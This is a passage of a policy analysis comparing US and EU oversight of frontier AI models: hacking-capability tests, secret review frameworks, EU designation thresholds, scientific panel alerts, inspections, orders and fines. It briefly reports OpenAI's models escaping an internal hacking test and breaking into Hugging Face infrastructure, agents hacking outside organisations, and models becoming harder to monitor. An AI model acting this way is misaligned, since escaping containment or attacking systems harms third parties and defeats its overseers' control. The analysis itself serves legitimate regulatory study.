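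The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", which are those that score above a threshold on the test. The Commerce Department, which houses the US center, has only a consulting role in both.

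Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. Early access is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get access to it.

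The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to those partners. Many accounts wrongly give the public release as the end point. If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March, the government could have the model from 30 January. The public release would come later, and the order sets no limit on how much later.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone culture a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model. The center could still test that model for biological risks under its own agreements if the developer was willing.

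The order also expressly rules out reading its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before releasing a model. Just Security argues that this conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and the order does not invoke one.

The NSA director has the most important decision. The order directs the agencies to determine the threshold, then adds that "such a determination" is for the director to make, in consultation with several other officials. Read strictly, this refers to the threshold, and the order does not specify who decides whether a particular model is above it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that if one official both sets and applies the standard,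 no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Another concern comes from the theory of delegation, in which a limit on an expert's discretion protects the government because someone other than the expert fixed it in advance. An official who can move the threshold can include or exclude almost any model. But a threshold for hacking ability has to move as models and defences improve, and few people outside the intelligence agencies know enough to move it sensibly.

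The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently cannot know what would qualify them.

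### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the agencies had finished the framework on time, but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that developers of open-source models were largely left out of that preview.

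The White House has not published the framework since. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, as Allen (2026) explains on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. A week later more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

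The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying list of withheld records. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cited for the legal basis. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government drew those partners from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. So companies apparently submit customers' names, and officials approve them.

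The letter cites the exemption for classified national security information as one reason for withholding the framework. In August, however, Constantin had reported that only the test and the thresholds were classified, not the framework itself. The framework may contain classified passages, or the government may have changed its position. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter.

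Keeping the test itself secret is easy to defend, because publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers too. The reason for keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. Publishing them would show small developers how to join and let everyone else see what a company has agreed to when it says its model has gone through government review.

### Whether companies can really refuse

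American officials have also restricted models without using the framework. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June. Within days the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that shut out British users, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models from American users too. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

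Two weeks later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was launching GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the broad release. The earliest of the 28 messages about trusted partners dates from 25 June, the day before the limited launch, so officials were already approving partners five weeks before the framework was complete.

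In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner concludes from these events that the United States now has a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Conner is a critic of the administration, but he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI's announcement is the best evidence for his view, because the company had a reason to launch widely but held back when officials asked. The announcement does not establish why OpenAI agreed. The company may have feared the treatment that Anthropic had received, or thought the request sensible.

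It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department could lawfully repeat what it did to Anthropic. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules are a poor fit for AI models. The department might have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that thought the controls unlawful could go to court, but it would lose sales while waiting for a judgment.

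None of this gives the US center power over developers. But its parent department has shown that it can take a model off the market, and a company will presumably consider that when deciding whether to hand over a version of its model without safeguards.

### The September pledge

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the largest technology companies at the White House and announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which he called "morally binding". Those present included Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies are to have internal controls that keep their technology behaving as intended, fix problems promptly and work with external auditors. The auditors are to check those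 controls and check that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Trump mentioned a board to oversee safety but did not say who would sit on it.

The pledge addresses what a model might do without anyone intending it, which Executive Order 14409 does not cover. The order is about what a hacker could do with a model. The pledge also brought in Meta, which had no announced agreement with the US center.

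But the commitment is a weaker source of information for the government than the testing agreements. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and need not publish what the auditors find, and the text mentions no penalty for breaking the commitment. An auditor whom the company selects and pays has more reason than a government tester to avoid harsh conclusions.

### Pressure without legal force

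Governments that cannot compel a company can still make refusal unpleasant, for example through publicity. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 made the news in Britain, which must have been unwelcome to a company that markets itself on safety. The coverage did not prevent a second case the same month, possibly because Washington had left the company no choice. Publicity can put even less pressure on companies in the United States, because the government has not disclosed which ones take part in the framework, and outsiders cannot tell a developer that skipped the review from one that completed it.

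Governments are also large customers. TechTarget doubts that the American framework is voluntary in practice for companies that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. The administration has already used its position as a buyer against an AI company. Since February 2026 the Defense Department has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use its models. The dispute was not about testing, but other developers will have noticed it. This pressure works best on companies with a lot of government business and hardly at all on small developers that give their models away.

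Companies may also want the testers' expertise, particularly on weapons, where they can't get the secret information themselves. Of all the incentives to cooperate, this gives companies the most reason to be open, because testers can't help much with a model they have barely seen, but it applies only to subjects on which governments know more than companies do. Morrison Foerster advises clients that early engagement may let them shape the network of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. Testers, in turn, may soften their criticism, at least in public, because they depend on companies for future access.

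Finally, a company may cooperate in the hope of avoiding a strict law, but only if it believes that such a law could pass. British ministers have done little to create that belief. When a Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in May where the AI bill was, Narayan talked about the government's plan for economic growth. In the United States, members of Congress have introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts to deal with the problem. For the threat of legislation to improve testing, companies would also have to think that sharing their models now makes a strict law less likely. If they think a bad test result would give legislators a reason to act, the threat encourages them to share less.

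## Designation: who decides that a model poses systemic risk

In the United States, a classified hacking test determines which models count as covered frontier models, but a developer can still decline to submit one. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must by law assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Whether a model is classed as posing systemic risk depends partly on a calculation and partly on officials' judgment.

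### Two routes into the category

The Act provides two routes, and the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the amendments of July 2026 left both in place. Under one, a model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives part of the Act's preamble, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication).

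The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), these include the model's size, its training data, the computation used to train it, its input and output types, its benchmark results and its reach in the EU market. The annex does not specify how much weight each criterion carries. Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows that officials can infer the computation from a training run's estimated cost, duration or energy use, which helps when a developer has not published a figure.

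Because reach is one of the criteria, the Commission could designate a model with ordinary abilities if it had a very large number of users. The Commission's research centre has published an outside study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation for a training run as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

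For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than three times the threshold, so the presumption applies. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The smaller model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

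The rule of thumb covers only the main training run. Under Recital 111, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that a model writes) also count towards the total. If the developer of the smaller model used another 4 × 10²⁴ operations for this work, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

Even if the total stays below the threshold, the smaller model may match the most advanced ones, and its developer would then have to notify the Commission, as the larger model's developer would. But the developer makes that comparison itself and has a commercial reason to find its model unexceptional. If it doesn't notify the Commission, the model enters the category only if the Commission notices and designates it.

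### Notification, rebuttal and reassessment

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the capability condition or the developer learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could have to notify the Commission before training ends.

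With its notification, the developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the condition. The Act treats this as an exception and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 require the argument to rest on what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer could, for example, submit test results showing that its large model is well behind the leading ones, but a promise to sell the model to careful customers would not be enough.

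If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them, and the model stays in the category. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The Commission may ask the scientific panel for advice on classification but doesn't have to.

The Commission has to justify designating a model that falls below the threshold. Six months after the decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. Read literally, this procedure is open only to developers of designated models, and not to a developer that tried to rebut the presumption and failed.

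| Step | Fixed by rule | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notifies the Commission | The two-week deadline and the 10²⁵ threshold | Whether a model below the threshold matches the most advanced ones |
| Developer contests the classification | The arguments must come with the notification | Which evidence to offer |
| Commission answers | It must reject weak arguments | What counts as weak |
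| Commission designates a model | It must consider the Annex XIII criteria | Whether to act, and how to weigh the criteria |
| Developer seeks reassessment | The six-month wait and the need for new reasons | Whether to reopen the case, and the result |
| Commission publishes a list of models | It must publish the list and keep it current | What to withhold as confidential |

There is little evidence so far of how the procedure works in practice. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but by early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have designated any model or published the list. Trade secrets might justify leaving out technical details, but hardly the name of a model already on sale. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German news site heise, reports that in September the Commission would not comment on which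 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. Developers may also have contested their classification without anyone outside knowing, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish notifications or its answers to them.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, two months before its own enforcement powers began. The panel has 60 members, the maximum under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed rules. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

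The Commission chose the panel's members from applicants to a public call. It had to take one to three people from each country in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, as long as suitable candidates applied. At least four-fifths of the members must come from those countries, and 49 of the 60 do, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The other 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair.

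During their term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publicly declare their other interests. The ban covers only present ties, so someone who has left a developer can join. It also covers only the member's own contracts, so a scientist whose employer tests models for a developer would presumably have to declare that interest but could still serve. A stricter rule would exclude some of the people who know frontier models best. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess these models as thin.

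The panel is less independent of the Commission than of developers. The Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and provides the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission also decides whether members serve a second term, so those who want one have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

### How the panel votes an alert

Panel members can start work on a qualified alert without a request from the Commission. Under Article 90, they need "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. This low standard of proof suits scientists who have seen little of the model. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons and name a contact at the developer, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page.

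The vote is more demanding, because an alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. A few unusually cautious scientists therefore cannot send one alone, which gives the Commission less reason to discount an alert as the view of the panel's most worried members. But many members have other jobs, and 31 would have to take an interest in the same model. Reaching that number could depend on whether the panel's voting rules treat silence as consent, which the implementing regulation allows.

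The panel can also ask the AI Office to formally request information from a developer. Each of the panel's tasks has a rapporteur, who leads it, and up to two contributors. The rapporteur needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to ask for a request. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors see what the developer sends. Most of the members voting on an alert might therefore have to rely on an account of the evidence from at most three colleagues.

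The regulation also provides pay only for work the AI Office requests, so an alert that members prepare on their own initiative is apparently unpaid. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates investigate less when their boss may overrule them, and the lack of pay gives members even less reason to investigate. Some members care enough about AI risk to do it anyway, but checking a model takes time that a busy professor may not have.

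### What the Commission must do with an alert

The AI Office must evaluate every alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its enforcement powers, such as demanding information or testing the model. The two weeks start when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay the start by asking the panel for more information. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It must also involve panel members as advisers. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

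Beyond this the Commission is free to disagree, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers. The preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as warnings that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a preamble only helps to interpret the law. The two-week deadline does not apply to designation, which comes under Article 52. The panel could warn that the 70-billion-parameter model belongs in the category, and the AI Office could demand documents within two weeks and then leave the classification undecided for a year.

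The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. This is strange, because closing an alert is the more serious refusal. A duty to publish reasons would make a warning harder to ignore and still leave the decision with the Commission. The panel's opinions and recommendations are normally public, apart from confidential material, but the regulation does not make clear whether this applies to alerts.

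The panel does not appear to have sent an alert so far, but it has had influence in a less formal way. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This required no majority vote, but it depended on the AI Office wanting the panel's input, and an alert is most useful when the Office does not want that input.

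### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a model for months without releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments. Whether the Act covers such a model is disputed, because the rules for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the EU market.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* interprets the Act more narrowly, as regulating only models on the EU market and excluding models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before that. On this reading, the developer of an unreleased model would have no duties under these rules, however dangerous the model was.

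The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a model can also count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models used only for internal processes are exempt if the process is not essential to a product or service for others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model does not pose systemic risk. A frontier model fails the last condition, so its developer cannot rely on this exemption.

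The developer could still reply that it is only doing research, or that it runs the model in California and has put nothing into service in Europe. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from the testing organisation Apollo Research, sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use and then examines the objections, in particular the exception for scientific research. That exception is hard to apply at an AI company, which may use the same model to repair payroll software and to help design the model's successor.

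The notification rule gives the broader reading some support, because developers must notify the Commission when they learn that a model will meet the capability condition, which can be long before release. But lawmakers may have wanted early notification only so that the Commission would be ready for the release, so the rule does not prove that all the other duties start then too.

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), by Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, who is also a member of the scientific panel, argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI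 and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubt about whether the Act covers escaped models.

The AI Office has since asked both companies about every case in which a model breached containment. It evidently thinks it is allowed to ask what happens inside a laboratory, but a company can answer without conceding that the Act covers its unreleased models. If the Act does not cover them, the EU can compel developers only once a model is on the market, whereas the British and American institutes have, by agreement, tested some models before release.

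### A fixed threshold or expert discretion

Developers, investors and rivals can work out before training whether a model will cross the compute threshold. The threshold also leaves little to dispute in a particular case. A company that dislikes the result can lobby to change the threshold, but it would have to argue publicly about a number that applies to everyone. A designation, by contrast, concerns one company, which can make its case privately to officials whose institution is also responsible for promoting AI in Europe.

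The threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, so an expert who wants stricter rules cannot push a model over it by exaggerating the risks. The developer could misreport the amount, but officials can compare the reported figure with the model's size, cost and energy use.

Such a simple threshold can misclassify models. A developer may exceed it with a mediocre model by wasting computation on poor data, while another with better methods may match the leading models and stay below it. The Act calls computation only an approximation of capability, and the number of operations doesn't show how many people use a model or which tools it can operate.

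These errors grow with time, and they need different corrections. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as hardware gets cheaper, more companies can exceed 10²⁵ with models far from the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The first change matters more to someone worried about what a model can do in absolute terms. However, the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, which favours raising the threshold as those models improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary and to add benchmarks. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July 2026, and choosing a new one would take expert judgment.

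The Act allows discretion that can correct the threshold's errors. A developer whose model is above the threshold can persuade the Commission to exclude it from the category, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Annex XIII limits the Commission's freedom to designate only loosely, because its criteria are broad and the Commission can amend them itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

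The correction for models above the threshold will probably work better than the one for models below it. A developer above the threshold knows its own model, wants to escape the duties and can pay lawyers to argue its case. A developer below the threshold does not want to draw attention to a capable model, so others have to find it. That task would fall mainly to the panel's part-time scientists and to the AI Office unit for systemic-risk models, which Christoph described in May as small.

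## What the EU can demand, order and fine

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models even if they are outside the systemic-risk category, with exemptions for some open-source ones. Developers must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also publish a summary of their training content.

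For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds the duties on risk, incidents and cybersecurity. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm WSGR.

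### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Under its Commitment 8, for example, a signatory must assign four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance). It must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

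Developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026, while Meta was the most prominent developer to stay out, according to Christoph. If the developer of a systemic-risk model doesn't follow the code, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", as quoted on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page. OpenAI can cite the code, whereas a company that hasn't signed has to devise its own method and persuade officials that it is good enough.

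In its guidelines, the Commission also promises signatories more trust, and warns other developers to expect more requests for information and more detailed ones. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account. But to impose a fine, it would have to show that the company had broken the Act, not just the code.

### Demanding information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require of a developer, and anything else it needs to check compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). The Commission doesn't have to suspect the developer of wrongdoing. A British minister could only ask the developer to provide the same documents voluntarily.

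The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This gives the developer some protection, because it can object to questions that go beyond the stated purpose. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

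Officials may find it hard to tell whether a developer's answer is complete. One check is a secure channel the AI Office has opened for people working with developers to report possible violations. It has opened another for businesses that build on the developers' models. Neither channel helps if the developer never ran the relevant test, because there is no result to disclose.

### Inspecting a model

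The AI Office can also test a model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to check compliance when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. In the second case, the AI Office could inspect a systemic-risk model without first asking its developer for information. It must consult the AI Board before testing but doesn't need the Board's consent.

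The Act mentions access through APIs, which let other programs use a model, and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the details and also allows access to the model's weights, the computers that host it, and tools for inspecting and changing the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything that the developer's own employees can use.

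The EU regulation requires a developer to remove technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". If the AI Office were testing whether a model can break into a practice network and the ordinary version refused to try, the Office could argue that the model's safeguards are such a constraint. In a British or American test, the developer decides whether to supply a version without safeguards.

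The AI Office can set a minimum speed for the connection, so that a developer can't delay the tests with a slow one. It can also make the developer switch off the logs of what testers do. A developer could use those logs to see which tasks the AI Office was using and train the model to do well on them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, and can choose members of the scientific panel without a further selection procedure. To judge an expert's independence, it considers shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment because of an objection only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

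Technology companies disliked the draft of these rules. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), the trade association CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models' security. The worry about security is reasonable, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it and train its safeguards away, and every additional person or computer with access to the weights gives thieves another target. The final regulation requires experts to maintain "appropriate security protocols" but sets no technical standard for them.

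A developer that considers a demand for access unlawful can ask the EU courts to annul it. Under general EU law, the developer must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends the demand.

### Ordering changes

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may require of a developer:

- to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which covers the EU representatives of foreign developers
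- to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
- to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so what the article calls "requests" are orders in practice. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before making one. Developers have a right to know about procedures that affect them, to put their case and to challenge the outcome, as RGPD's *Article 94* explains. They can bring that challenge in the EU courts, which can annul an unlawful order.

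The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model, but Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model withdrawn. It requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The difference may be smaller in practice, because EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, and a court would be unlikely to uphold a withdrawal based on weak evidence.

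Article 55 is also missing from the first item on the list, so the Commission could not use that item to order a developer to redo a careless risk assessment. It could instead fine the developer for the infringement, or evaluate the model and order the developer to reduce any risk the evaluation found. The omission may be a drafting error, since Article 91 covers the documents that Article 55 requires.

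The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, because an evaluation could take months and a dangerous model might cause harm sooner. The Commission must first have made a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

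The power to block sales as an interim measure is the EU's closest equivalent to what the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic's models in June. It may also be the EU power that is easiest to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, and they authorise the Commission only to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A developer could argue that a power to block sales needed the approval of the European Parliament and the Council.

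Even a valid withdrawal order would apply only to the EU market. The developer could keep selling the model in other countries and using it in its laboratory in California.

### Turning an offer into a binding commitment

A case can also end in a settlement. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers during the structured dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

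If the AI Office feared that a developer's models could escape during testing, the developer could offer to cut its test computers off from the internet and have outsiders check the isolation every three months. If the Commission accepted, the developer would avoid an order and probably a fine, and the Commission would get the change without having to prove an infringement. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

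The procedure makes good use of the developer's knowledge, since its engineers know best which fixes are practical. But the developer also chooses what to offer. A company that wants weaker measures than the Commission does will tend to propose the least it expects officials to accept, and officials who know the model less well may not realise the company could have done more.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the decision relied on misleading information or if the risks change significantly. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine. The Commission would presumably either treat the breach as a failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 or prove the original infringement.

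### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To do so, it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and failing to give access for an evaluation.

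The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Any fine must be proportionate to the infringement.

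The 3% ceiling in Article 101 applies to all four grounds, with no lower tier for information failures. Some commentary gives a lower maximum, such as Christoph, who puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for developers that fail to comply with information requests or deny access for an evaluation. The 1% figure comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk systems, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine for a misleading answer is €600 million, rather than the €200 million that the 1% figure would give.

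Article 101 also refers to a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that grows for as long as a company refuses to comply, but does not give the Commission the power to impose one. A very rich developer could therefore decide that keeping inspectors out was worth a fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for an extension. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting evidence. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file, apart from the Commission's internal documents, if they agree not to pass on what they read.

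The Commission generally has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice has broader powers to review fines than other decisions. It can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the risk of an increase gives a developer some reason to hesitate before appealing.

### The first four months

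From August 2025, before it could fine developers, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assessed and reduced systemic risks. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission called these dialogues a "first tool of choice" and said they would continue after August 2026, with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue was not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

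The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the contents to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions about copyright went to companies that had not published their training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain:

- how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing their models
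- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

On copyright, the Commission used its formal power on companies that had not responded to informal contact. For up to a year, some of them had already had a legal duty to publish a summary, but nobody could enforce it, and it was evidently not enough to make them comply.

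Even so, the Commission began gently, with letters titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can't be fined for ignoring a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Euractiv describes a similar process here. If a company doesn't answer the first request, the Commission sends a second, and only then can the company be fined for silence. Article 101 of the AI Act does not spell out this extra step.

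In October the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

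The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, Cornelißen reported. By 6 December it had announced no evaluation, order or fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg, reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal proceedings that month.

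In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The EU could do this through an inspection under Article 92, but not through more questionnaires. The AI Office has begun to prepare for inspections by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as an adviser whose work includes model testing.

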